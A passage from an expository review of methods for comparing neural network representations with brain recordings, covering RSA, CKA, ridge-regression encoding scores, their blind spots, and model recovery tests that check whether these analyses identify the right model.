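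Here $X_p^{\,r}$ holds the responses of region r in person p, $Y_t^{\,1}$ to $Y_t^{\,N}$ hold the responses of all N regions in another person t, and M is a similarity measure such as RSA. The researchers get a model's pattern by replacing $X_p^{\,r}$ with the activations of one layer, then correlate that pattern with the brain's.

Suppose V1 in one brain scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 against V1, V4 and a face region in another brain. Model A scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 against the same three regions, and model B scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The two models tie on V1, but A's scores correlate with those of the first brain's V1 at nearly 1, while B's correlate at nearly −1 because B resembles the face region more than V1.

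The patterns were stable across people. With RSA, the average correlation between one person's pattern and a reference built from the others was between 0.68 and 0.91, depending on the region. As an independent check, the researchers compared the patterns with a map of nerve-fibre connections averaged over 1,065 people. The patterns matched the map better than chance in six regions, all in the early or upper (dorsal) visual areas. They did not do so in the ventral regions most involved in recognising objects, so the only evidence for the patterns there is their consistency across people.

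Models with equivalent scores had clearly different patterns, and no model matched people's patterns as closely as people's patterns matched each other. The models with the highest scores often weren't the ones that matched people's patterns best. V-JEPA 2, which had the highest overall scores, matched the patterns of most regions poorly. When Höfling and colleagues kept only the models that were equivalent to the best on both tests, few remained in most regions, and V-JEPA 2 was ruled out in most regions.

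Failing this test weakens some claims of similarity more than others. Measured by linear predictivity, V-JEPA 2 matched V1 and later visual areas about equally well. A layer could do this by containing V1's features along with many others. Such a layer would share readable information with V1 without representing images the way V1 does.

### Equal accuracy, different dimensions

Two models can also tie in a single region by predicting different parts of its activity. Suppose a region's responses vary equally in two independent ways, one related to animacy and the other to size. A model that perfectly predicts the first and misses the second explains 50 percent of the variance, and so does a model that does the reverse.

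Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a method to detect this. They used fMRI responses from eight people who had repeatedly viewed the same 515 photographs. First they split the responses into two halves and fitted a regression from one half to the other. The regression identifies patterns of activity across voxels that recur when a person sees the same photographs again. Averaging over many random splits gave a list of directions in response space, each with a weight $\omega_j$ for how consistently it recurred. On average, the first three directions carried 88.6 percent of the total weight.

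Next, they predicted the same responses from a model or from another person's brain, and measured how much of each direction the predictions could express. This number, $c_j$, is 1 if the predictions fully include direction j and 0 if they miss it. The coverage of the first k directions is the weighted average:

$$\text{coverage}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \omega_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \omega_j}$$

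If two directions have weights of 0.8 and 0.4, a model that includes only the first has a coverage of 1 at k = 1 and 0.67 at k = 2, while a model that includes only the second has a coverage of 0 and 0.33. Other people's brains scored very high, with an average coverage of 0.96 for the first direction and 0.87 for the first ten.

Nakamura and colleagues tested four image networks, each in a trained version and a version with random weights. In 29 cases, the trained and untrained versions of a network predicted the brain with nearly the same accuracy, differing by 0.0024 on average. Coverage, averaged over the first ten values of k, was 0.149 higher for the trained versions. When two human brains predicted a third equally accurately, their coverage differed by less than 0.035 in 90 percent of cases. The difference exceeded 0.035 in 23 of the 29 pairs of networks, and the trained network had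 the higher coverage in 21 of those 23.

An untrained network has no concepts, so a tie would count against the third premise in a brain region that represents kinds of objects. The study covered only V1 to V4, the early and intermediate visual areas, where much of the signal concerns simple visual features, so its ties don't show that an untrained network would tie in such a region. When Raugel and colleagues averaged over a much wider area of the brain, they found a large difference, with DINOv3's mean correlation rising from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after.

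Nakamura and colleagues don't assign meanings to the directions, since the directions can rotate into one another across similar solutions. Their method can show that an untrained network lacks something human brains share, but it can't identify what that is.

### The case for one shared representation

A more optimistic explanation for the ties is that good models have learned nearly the same thing. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should come to represent the world that produced both.

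Huh and colleagues' main argument is that every task a network has to solve rules out some ways of representing the world. Few representations work for a thousand tasks, though many work for a single easy one, so more capable networks have fewer options. They extend this to brains, which face similar tasks and similar data. On this view, a convolutional network and a transformer score equally well because their design differences no longer much affect what they learn.

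They support it with a measure that involves no fitted weights, so an overly flexible regression can't explain the result. For each image, they find the k images that a network represents as most similar, and check how many of them another network also picks:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_f(i) \cap N_g(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_f(i)$ and $N_g(i)$ are the k nearest neighbours of image i in networks f and g. If the networks share four of every ten neighbours, the alignment is 0.4. With 1,000 images, two unrelated networks would share about one neighbour in a hundred.

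Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other. They then compared vision models given pictures with language models given only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the information each sense carries may prevent full convergence. For example, touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

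*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the idea on brains. It used CKA, which also involves no fitted weights, to compare 594 vision models and 36 language models with four people's fMRI responses to photographs. Performance on standard benchmarks correlated positively with similarity to the brain, at 0.53 for vision models and 0.89 for language models.

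These correlations show that better models are closer to the brain, but not how close they are. The language models' task was also unusual, since their input was captions of the photographs that people were viewing. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version therefore describes the language results as reflecting "visual-semantic alignment".

Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training. In the language models, similarity to the brain levelled off after about 10 percent of training, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half their maximum. In the 2025 version, they suggested that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher capabilities. In the 2026 version, they more cautiously call them "a robust early-emerging correlate of learning". The timing also weakens the third premise, because similarity that has already levelled off can't depend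 on what the model has yet to learn.

The DINOv3 study is the best causal evidence for the convergence view, because Raugel and colleagues varied model size, amount of training and type of image separately. All three affected the scores. Larger models reached higher final scores, with most of the gain in later regions such as the prefrontal cortex. During training, scores for early visual areas approached their final level sooner than scores for prefrontal areas. But a model with about 50 times as many parameters raised the average correlation only from 0.096 to 0.107. All the models belonged to one family, so the study can't show that different designs converge.

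### Where the two readings disagree

If models and brains are converging, models that score equally well on one measure should score similarly on others, and better models should be more similar to the brain. If models tie because the measure is insensitive to their differences, they should score differently on a stricter test, and some of the tied models should be plainly deficient.

The results on alignment patterns favour the second reading. Models with tied scores differed in their alignment patterns, and the family with the highest scores did poorly on this measure. The second reading also predicts plainly deficient models, and the untrained networks in the study by Nakamura and colleagues are examples. Simulations in which researchers know the right answer test the second reading more directly.

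But the recovery results also support a modest form of convergence. Training usually moved a network towards the directions that human brains share, even when prediction accuracy stayed the same, so accuracy did not reveal a real similarity, just as it had not revealed a real difference.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer a way to reconcile the two readings. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found a set that the networks shared. These shared dimensions were also the most similar to human fMRI responses. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

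Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, accepts convergence as the default but argues that models stop converging well before they match the brain. Artificial networks explain only about half the variance in the responses of neurons in high-level visual cortex, and that figure has hardly changed in ten years. He cites work showing that once vision models exceed roughly 70 percent accuracy on a standard image-recognition test, they explain less of this variance as their accuracy rises. He also cites work in which training on more data kept making models' behaviour more human, but their match to neurons levelled off.

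Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between recognition accuracy and brain similarity, which seems to contradict this decline. But their 594 models ranged from weak to strong, and a correlation across that range can be positive even if the trend reverses among the best models. They also compared similarity structures in fMRI, while the decline is in how much variance models explain in neurons.

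Mineault attributes the small set of shared dimensions to Chen and Bonner's method, which is most sensitive to dimensions along which responses vary a lot. Such measures barely detect the many low-variance dimensions that networks also have. Models can therefore share a small set of dimensions and still each have many that are specific to them.

It is unclear how much of this core is conceptual. Höfling and colleagues suspect that moderate similarity between models and brains mostly reflects general statistical regularities of natural images, which both systems have to process. The core could also include broad distinctions, such as living versus non-living. But if reducing a network to ten dimensions barely changes its similarity score, the score can't depend much on the other dimensions. If the reduction removes the difference between a cup and a bowl, a network could lack that distinction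 and score almost as well.

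## How much of the fit comes from the mapping

A network can also predict a brain region that responds very differently to two kinds of image, even when the difference between them in the network is so small that it hardly affects which images the network represents as similar. If a cup and a bowl differ a hundredth as much in the network as in the brain, the regression can make the weight on that difference a hundred times larger. The fourth premise of the argument excludes such cases by requiring the match to lie in the model's features, without this rescaling by the fitted mapping.

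### Rescaled features, identical predictions

Let X be the table of a model's features and w the fitted weights for one voxel, so that the predictions are Xw. A second model has the features XA, where A is any invertible matrix, such as one that stretches some directions and mixes others. If the second model's weights are $A^{-1}w$, its predictions are

$$(XA)(A^{-1}w) = X(AA^{-1})w = Xw$$

The two models can therefore make the same predictions. Ordinary least squares picks the predictions closest to the measured responses, so it picks the same ones for both models, provided there are enough stimuli to determine the weights. The predictions for held-out stimuli are also identical, so the models get the same score in every voxel.

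Their geometries can still be very different, as in the example of the mouse, the elephant and the truck. Suppose the first model has one feature for animacy and one for size, and the second has the same features but multiplies animacy by 0.01. If a voxel has a weight of 2 on the first model's animacy feature, a weight of 200 on the second's gives the same prediction. We therefore can't tell from an unpenalised score whether animacy is a major distinction in a model or a very minor one.

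### What the ridge penalty restores

Ridge regression penalises the weight of 200 far more than the weight of 2. If a model's activations have variance v along some direction, and there are n training stimuli, ridge regression keeps this fraction of the least-squares weight:

$$\frac{nv}{nv + \lambda}$$

This is the earlier shrinkage formula, because s² equals nv when the features have a mean of zero. With 1,000 stimuli and a penalty of 10, a direction with a variance of 1 keeps 99 percent of its weight, while one with a variance of 0.0001 keeps about 1 percent.

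Suppose a voxel responds equally to animacy and size, which are uncorrelated across the stimuli and each have a variance of 1. With ridge regression, the first model predicts the voxel's signal almost perfectly. In the second model, animacy has a variance of only 0.0001, so the prediction contains 99 percent of the size component but 1 percent of the animacy component. This prediction correlates with the signal at 0.71, about the same as if the model had no animacy feature. Ridge scores are therefore higher for models whose high-variance directions match the brain's responses.

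How strongly it does so depends on the data. Researchers choose the penalty by cross-validation, which tends to select a smaller one when the responses are less noisy. With a penalty of 0.001, the faint animacy direction would keep 99 percent of its weight. Adding stimuli has a similar effect. With a million photographs and the original penalty of 10, the direction would keep 91 percent. The original problem therefore returns as datasets improve, because ridge scores become less sensitive to a model's geometry.

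### Where the prediction error comes from

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, turned this dependence into a formula for a model's expected error. They split the model's activations into independent directions of variation across the stimuli. Direction i has a variance $v_i$, and $W_i$ is the share of the variance in the brain's responses that lies along it. The error, as a fraction of the total response variance, is

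$$\text{error} = \sum_i W_i E_i, \qquad E_i = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\kappa}{n v_i + \kappa}\right)^2$$

The number κ acts as an effective penalty, and the fraction in brackets is the part of the weight that shrinkage removes. The factor in front accounts for the error of estimating many weights from limited data. Both numbers follow from the variances, the number of training stimuli and the chosen penalty λ:

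$$\kappa = \lambda + \kappa \sum_i \frac{v_i}{n v_i + \kappa}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \frac{n v_i^2}{(n v_i + \kappa)^2}$$

For example, suppose a model has 200 directions, each with variance 1, and researchers fit it to 100 stimuli without a penalty. Then κ is 100 and γ is 0.5. Each $E_i$ is 0.5, so the regression captures half of the signal. The effective penalty is well above zero even though the researchers set none. This happens whenever a model has more directions than there are training stimuli, as large networks usually do. The proof of identical predictions doesn't apply in these cases, because many sets of weights fit the training data equally well and the usual solution is the smallest of them.

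Under the formula, a model can score well because its errors $E_i$ are low or because most of the brain's variance lies along the directions where they are low. Suppose a model has two directions with $E_1$ = 0.1 and $E_2$ = 0.9. The total error is 0.26 if 80 percent of the brain's variance lies along the first direction, and 0.74 if 80 percent lies along the second. The two cases differ only in how the model's directions line up with the brain, which Canatar and colleagues call alignment.

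They tested the theory on 516 layers from 32 vision networks, using recordings from four visual areas in monkeys. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones. They then asked why trained networks predict IT cortex better than untrained ones. Using the formula, they combined the variances from a trained network with the alignment from an untrained copy, and vice versa. The trained network's alignment gave a low error with either set of variances. Since the fitting procedure is the same for both networks, this is good evidence that training improves the features themselves. It supports the fourth premise, but only for the improvement that comes from training.

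In V1, by contrast, early layers predicted responses better than late layers did, mainly because of how their variance was distributed, and alignment made little difference. Which layer looks most brain-like can also depend on the number of training images. Among several layers of one network, the same late layer had the lowest error in IT with few training images and the highest with many.

Canatar and colleagues had only 135 stimuli for V1 and V2, and the theory assumes that brain responses have no noise. The theory also shows that models with equal scores can fail in different ways. An error of 0.4 can come from one direction that the model misses, or from four directions that each contribute 0.1.

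### Effective dimensionality

A model that spreads its variance over many directions gives the regression more to choose from. Effective dimensionality measures this spread:

$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

Four directions with a variance of 1 each have an effective dimensionality of 4. Raising one of the variances to 10 lowers the effective dimensionality to 1.6.

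Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, compared 568 layers of convolutional networks. Layers with higher effective dimensionality were better at predicting responses to new images in monkey IT and in a human region that supports object recognition. The relationship held separately among trained and untrained networks. It also held for the same layer compared across networks, so it doesn't just reflect depth or the number of units. The researchers did not find it in monkey V1.

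Elmoznino and Bonner use a simulation to explain why higher-dimensional models should generally predict brain activity better, even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional. A model with a single direction can predict brain activity only if that direction happens to be the right one, but a model with many needs only some of them to overlap with the brain's, because the regression can pick those out. If they are right, part of a high score comes from the variety of features available to the regression, which makes the score weaker evidence of shared concepts.

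But the relationship also appeared with RSA, which has no weights to fit, so the regression can't be the whole explanation. Higher-dimensional networks were better at learning 50 new object categories from 50 images each. A good visual system may need rich features, in which case networks that have them should score higher.

Other studies do not find the relationship. Canatar and colleagues found no strong correlation between effective dimensionality and prediction error in any of their datasets, as their theory suggests, because the error also depends on alignment. Conwell and colleagues found none across trained networks of many designs. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) found that the number of features, a cruder measure, correlated modestly with scores in V4 (r = 0.46) but not in IT.

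Elmoznino and Bonner reply that comparisons across architectures are misleading because design choices such as normalisation change a network's variances in ways unrelated to what it has learned. Unlike Canatar and colleagues, they averaged each feature over all positions in the image before measuring dimensionality, and their result was weaker without this step. The evidence supports a link between dimensionality and encoding scores among similar convolutional networks, but not the broader claim that encoding scores are mostly a measure of dimensionality.

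### Grid cells and Goodhart's law

The broader claim comes from a dispute about navigation. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire when an animal reaches any point on a regular hexagonal lattice. Several groups had reported that neural networks develop such cells when they learn path integration, the task of tracking one's position from one's own speed and direction. In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues used regression to predict recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex with such networks, and concluded that the networks were excellent models of the region.

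In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) summarise results from more than 11,000 networks they had trained to track position. Most learned to do so, but few developed anything like grid cells. Grid cells appeared when the researchers trained the networks to produce an output that earlier teams had designed to create them, and that output didn't improve navigation. The regression scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective dimensionality, so each doubling of dimensionality added about the same amount to the score. Schaeffer and colleagues point to similar patterns in monkey vision and human hearing.

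Schaeffer took the argument further in a 2024 position paper, *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, arguing that the field never defined what makes a model good, used predictivity as a proxy and then overfitted to it. This would be a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. On this view, ranking models by score mainly shows which features suit linear regression. Another version of the paper, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, is milder and calls the method overused.

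The grid-cell case shows that a network can predict a region well yet lack one of the region's best-known properties, so a high score alone does not establish a shared mechanism. It is less certain that dimensionality explains high scores in general. The two would also be correlated if training produced features that were both richer and more brain-like, and the swaps by Canatar and colleagues suggest that better alignment is the main reason trained networks predict IT better. Rather than give up on prediction, Feather and colleagues keep it as one requirement and compare a network's score with what other brains achieve, although any bias in the regression also affects that comparison.

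### Changing a score without changing the answers

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, tested how much a single network's score for predicting monkey IT cortex can change while its outputs stay almost fixed. The weights of a large network can change slightly in many directions with hardly any effect on its outputs. The researchers repeatedly changed the weights in such directions, choosing those that raised or lowered the score, and corrected any drift in the outputs after each step.

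One study started with the top model on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard and produced versions of it that scored as low as 0.618 and as high as 0.719, although the top predicted category stayed the same for at least 94 percent of images. The scores of seven different architectures tested in the same way spanned only about 0.075. *System identification of neural systems* (2023), which also tests whether the method can identify a known model, found that scores across markedly different architectures had a standard deviation below 0.03.

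If we judge a network's concepts by how it classifies images, the two versions have nearly the same concepts but clearly different brain scores. But part of that gap comes from tailoring the network to particular data. On recording sites and images that the researchers had not used for steering, scores ranged over 0.039, about half the spread across architectures. The researchers also deliberately searched for extreme versions, so ordinary training may produce less variation. Even so, small differences on such a leaderboard are weak evidence that one architecture is more brain-like than another.

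### A few dozen directions carry the score

A good score may also involve only a small part of the model. Paris and Finn (2026) measured the size of that part in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*. They used recordings from electrodes on or in the brain while people listened to a podcast or watched the film *Cars 2*, and fMRI recordings of people hearing stories. The features came from five trained language models, including GPT2-xl and Llama 3 8B, and an untrained GPT-2.

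The researchers used reduced-rank regression. They first fitted a ridge regression from all of a layer's features to all the recording sites. They then found the k patterns across sites that accounted for most of the predicted activity, and used the fitted weights to trace them back to k directions in the model. Finally, they discarded the rest of the layer, fitted a new regression on those k directions and tested it on held-out data.

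Between 1 and 3 percent of the dimensions were enough to recover the full score. For a layer of GPT2-xl, which has 1,600 dimensions, that would be 16 to 48. The reduced model often did slightly better than the full one, presumably because it had fewer useless dimensions to fit noise with.

Paris and Finn repeated the test with each layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. They typically needed hundreds of components to do equally well, so the directions that best predict the brain are not the top principal components. This is compatible with the finding that training improves alignment in vision networks, since alignment can improve a lot and still be far from complete.

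Directions found in some people also worked for others. When the researchers chose directions without one participant's data and then fitted new weights for that participant, a few tens of directions were again enough. Directions transferred only partly between datasets. Some of the loss was associated with differences between the stimuli, but the recording method seemed to matter too. The directions chosen with the two electrode datasets emphasised similar linguistic information (r = 0.70), and neither set resembled the directions chosen with fMRI. Word concreteness, for instance, stood out only in the fMRI directions.

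Paris and Finn could read the loudness of the speech, among other properties, from the selected directions. The language models had received only a transcript, so they can't have represented loudness. The regression had apparently selected features of the text that correlate with loudness. Sentence position also stood out in all three datasets, which is consistent with the confounds that Hadidi and colleagues found in other recordings.

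A full encoding score supports a claim about a few dozen directions, selected with the help of brain data. The other 97 percent of the layer could be organised in almost any way without lowering the score. People who say that a language model's concepts match the brain's are usually making a broader claim, about the model as a whole. The untrained network was among the models tested, so a small set of predictive directions is not by itself evidence of learned concepts.

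There are two reasons to interpret this cautiously. First, a direction along which activations vary little may still have a large effect on the model's next word. Second, the recordings may be too coarse, and cleaner ones might reveal many more directions. Paris and Finn say they can't tell whether a few dozen directions capture all the signal in the data or whether the models lack part of it.

### From one-to-one matching to nonlinear mappings

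One response to these problems is to restrict the mapping. Thobani and colleagues call one class of mappings stricter than another if the first is a proper subset of the second. The main classes form a sequence, shown here for two systems with 768 units each.

| Mapping class | What the researcher can adjust | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Which unit pairs with which | None beyond the pairing |
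| Rotation | The orientation of the whole space | 294,528 |
| Linear | Also the stretching of each direction | 589,824 |
| Nonlinear | Also new features computed from the old ones | No fixed limit |

Soft matching, a variant of the first class, can match one unit partly to each of several others, so it can compare systems of different sizes. The usual measure for the second class is the Procrustes distance, the gap that remains after rotating one system as close as possible to the other. Because rotation can't enlarge a faint distinction, this measure suits claims about geometry.

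Cloos and colleagues (2024) tested what such comparisons can miss by adjusting artificial datasets to become more similar to recordings from five experiments on monkeys. Linear regression and CKA could give high similarity scores even when the artificial data did not encode the variables the monkeys needed for their task, but the Procrustes distance behaved differently.

At the other end of the sequence, a nonlinear mapping can supply the concept by itself. If the mapping could be any function, the raw pixels of a photograph would predict the signal in visual cortex perfectly, because the signal is a function of the photograph. That wouldn't show that the pixels contain the concept of a dog. Linear mappings are a compromise, since they can select and amplify what is already in the features but can't compute new combinations such as "round or red, but not both".

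Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues argued in *Beyond linear regression* (2022) that researchers should choose the mapping to fit their goal. Someone who wants the most accurate predictions, perhaps for a medical implant, has little reason to avoid a nonlinear mapping. But even a linear mapping is too flexible to show that a model and a brain have the same geometry.

### Using the mapping that links one brain to another

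A mapping that is too strict would fail to match even two people's brains, so Thobani and colleagues proposed using the strictest class of mappings that still works between brains.

To find that class, they looked for mappings that make the same area in two individuals look similar and different areas look different. They measured this with the silhouette score

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where a is the average dissimilarity between recordings of the same area in different individuals and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the score is 0.75. A mapping that is too strict might raise these to 0.7 and 0.9, which gives 0.22. One that is too flexible might lower them to 0.1 and 0.2, which gives 0.5.

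They first tried this on artificial "individuals", copies of one vision network trained from different random starting points. Soft matching did poorly on both accuracy and specificity. Linear regression did better, but predicted the middle layers only moderately well because of the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its summed input. Two networks were almost linearly related at every layer before that step, but less so after it. A mapping that undoes the function, applies a linear transformation and then reapplies the function predicted nearly as well as a seven-layer network fitted to a million images. It also separated the layers better than that more flexible network did.

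In recordings from 31 mice, linear regression again beat soft matching, and an approximate version of the new mapping did better than both. In human fMRI responses to 1,000 images, ridge regression did best of the methods tested, and regressions that forced most weights to zero did worse. The flexibility of ridge regression therefore has some justification for fMRI, because any stricter mapping would also fail to map one person's responses to another's.

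Thobani and colleagues also show that running the regression in both directions restores some of the ability to tell models apart that a flexible mapping loses. Predicting the brain from the model did not clearly separate networks whose units have a brain-like spatial layout from networks without one, but predicting the model from the brain did, because models with many features that the brain lacks score poorly in that direction. They acknowledge that researchers record only some of an animal's neurons, so a feature may seem to be missing from the brain when it is only missing from the data.

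Other evidence is less favourable to regression. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) compared models of 141 neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the monkey brain, and found that ridge regression scores barely distinguished the models, while a separate alignment score showed much larger differences. However, a score that separates models clearly may still rank them wrongly, and a strict score can exaggerate differences that don't matter.

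The comparison between brains also leaves a gap in the fourth premise. Two people's voxels sample the cortex in different places, so a linear mapping between them may do little more than correct for the sampling. The same class of mapping between a network and a person could hide a real difference in which things each represents as similar. That two brains need a linear mapping doesn't mean they need one that enlarges a faint direction a hundredfold. Researchers could check this by comparing the fitted mappings to see whether the one from the model stretches its space much more than the one from another brain does.

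### Blind spots of RSA and CKA

RSA and CKA usually fit no weights, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that they are sensitive to changes in a model that ridge regression can compensate for. They still don't avoid the problem entirely. Both start from the same table of similarities between stimuli, though they process it differently, and that table leaves out how individual units produce the similarities.

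Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, showed this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained 20 in the usual way and another 20 with an added term in the training objective that pushed units to specialise in a single digit. Both groups recognised about 98.5 percent of digits. The researchers then compared each group with the ordinary networks.

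| Measure of similarity to the ordinary networks | Ordinary | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last measure treats each unit as a point, places units with similar responses close together, and compares the resulting shapes. It was the only one of the four to detect the change. The networks also differed in behaviour, with the ordinary ones averaging 31.8 percent correct on heavily blurred digits and the specialised ones 28.2 percent.

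In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues also found that a well-chosen 5 percent of neurons could nearly reproduce the whole population's similarity scores. For RSA and CKA, even a random 5 percent was enough. We can therefore learn little from a high score about what most of the neurons are doing.

This rules out using RSA to show that two systems have the same units. It matters less for claims about shared concepts, because two people can share a concept without matching neuron for neuron, and because the difference on blurred digits was small. Bertram and colleagues say that their results limit the claims these measures can support but do not invalidate the measures.

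CKA has another weakness that bears more directly on concepts. *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026) argues that it mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and that agreement about categories dominates when the stimuli are varied. Suppose 1,000 images fall into ten equal categories. Two networks each give pairs from the same category a similarity of 1 and all other pairs a similarity of 0, plus independent random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their similarities would correlate at about 0.9, even though the networks don't agree about which images within a category are more alike. With images from only one category, the correlation would be about zero.

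In the study's comparison, the networks with the lowest capacity had the most similar representations under CKA. The study suggests that this is because small networks can represent only the broad categories that every competent classifier learns. When the stimuli were all dogs of various breeds, the representations differed clearly between architectures.

This complicates the evidence for convergence between models and brains, some of which relies on CKA and varied photographs. Agreement on broad categories is still relevant to concepts, since telling dogs from cars is part of having the concept of a dog. But a high CKA on varied photographs is weak evidence that a network represents two dogs similarly when they look alike to a person.

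## Tests in which the right model is known

Nobody knows in advance how the brain represents the stimuli, so researchers can't use brain data to tell which similarity measure to trust or which of two high-scoring networks is the better model. They can get around this with a model recovery test, in which they replace the brain with a network of their choice, run the usual analysis on its responses, and check whether the analysis picks the right network from a list of candidates.

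### The confusion matrix and its inverse

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes the standard procedure. The researcher generates data from model A, fits every candidate model to the data and notes which fits best. Repeating this many times with each model as the source gives a confusion matrix C, in which the entry $C_{AB}$ is the share of A's datasets that B fits best. If recovery is perfect, the model that generated a dataset always fits it best.

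In a real study, the researcher knows which model fits best and wants to know which one produced the data. If all the candidates were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \text{ produced the data} \mid A \text{ fits best}) = \frac{C_{AA}}{\sum_B C_{BA}}$$

How often a model is selected on its own data can differ greatly from how likely a selected model is to have produced the data. Wilson and Collins simulated five models of how people learn to choose between two slot machines. The first model was always selected on its own data, but it was also selected on much of the other models' data, so there was only a 54 percent chance that it had produced the data when it was selected. The fifth was selected on just 30 percent of its own data, but when it was selected, there was a 97 percent chance that it had produced the data. The models were also much easier to tell apart when their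 choices were less random, so a recovery test needs about as much noise as the real data.

### Six networks in place of the brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) applied this idea to brain scores in *System identification of neural systems*. They began with 15 networks scored on Brain-Score, the public benchmark. The standard deviation of the scores was only 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. Scores varied more in V1, where the three best networks had a first stage designed to mimic V1. The similar scores in the other three areas could mean that the networks are equally good models, or that the method can't distinguish them.

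Han and colleagues used six architectures as both candidates and targets. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks. CORnet-S is recurrent, meaning some of its connections loop back. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 mixes information across image patches without convolution or attention. The matching candidate was a separately trained copy of the target, with different initial weights, for every architecture except MLP-Mixer-B/16, where it was the target itself.

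The researchers showed the networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects, sampled 3,000 units from each target layer and predicted each unit with ridge regression. A candidate's score was the median correlation across units for its best layer. The responses contained no noise, and the sample was much larger than in monkey recordings, where the researchers estimate that electrodes cover the equivalent of 1 to 200 units per layer.

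Regression identified the right architecture for most target layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In some cases, the recurrent network CORnet-S scored highest when the target was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. This error matters because researchers have used such scores to argue that the brain's object-recognition pathway is recurrent. For other layers, the right architecture scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin.

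CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target, although some others scored nearly as high. The margins grew when the researchers used all the units in each layer, as might be possible with much denser brain recordings.

The choice of images also made a difference. Han and colleagues measured how far the right architecture stood out with an index:

$$\text{identifiability} = \frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}$$

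If the right architecture scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.14. The index was lower for images of texture and noise, which Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2, than for synthetic objects or photographs. But there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 in each of the other sets, which may explain part of the difference.

Han and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment, in which the candidates didn't include the target's exact architecture. They tested whether they could tell 12 convolutional networks from 14 transformers by how well each matched a target from one of the two families. With regression, the families didn't differ significantly for three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34 and one of the transformer ViT-L/16. With CKA, the numbers were one, seven and seven. CKA was better than regression at finding an exact match, but not at finding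 the right family when there was no exact match.

Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicts monkey visual cortex about as well as it predicts another AlexNet. If the correct architecture would score no higher, a better model of the brain would be hard to distinguish from AlexNet by its score.

### Twenty models that imitate human choices

Real data are noisier than this. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) ran a recovery test with realistic noise, using people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures instead of brain activity.

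They started with 20 vision models and fitted a square matrix W for each to 4.5 million human choices. As in the study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, W transforms the model's features to bring its similarities closer to people's. Avitan and Golan changed the penalty on W to

$$R(W) = \min_\gamma \|W - \gamma I\|_F^2$$

where I is the identity matrix and γ can be any number. The penalty is zero if W only rescales the whole space, so a heavy penalty pulls a model back towards its original geometry.

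Next, they made the models as inconsistent as people. They kept the earlier study's formula for the probability of each choice, but divided every similarity by a temperature, T. A higher temperature makes the choices more random. If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the model makes its preferred choice 67 percent of the time at T = 1 and 51 percent at T = 2. In a separate experiment, about 30 people had judged the same 1,000 triplets, and each person's choice matched the majority of the others 67.8 percent of the time. Avitan and Golan set each model's temperature to reproduce this figure.

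Each simulation used one of the 20 fitted models to generate answers to a new set of random triplets. For every model, including the source, a new W was then fitted to part of the data using the model's original features. The simulation selected the model that best predicted answers about pictures left out of the fitting. Pairing each of the 20 source models with 30 random sets of triplets gave 600 simulations for each amount of data. Guessing would find the right model 5 percent of the time.

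The right model won less than 20 percent of the time with a few thousand training triplets, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80 percent of the time even with 4.2 million.

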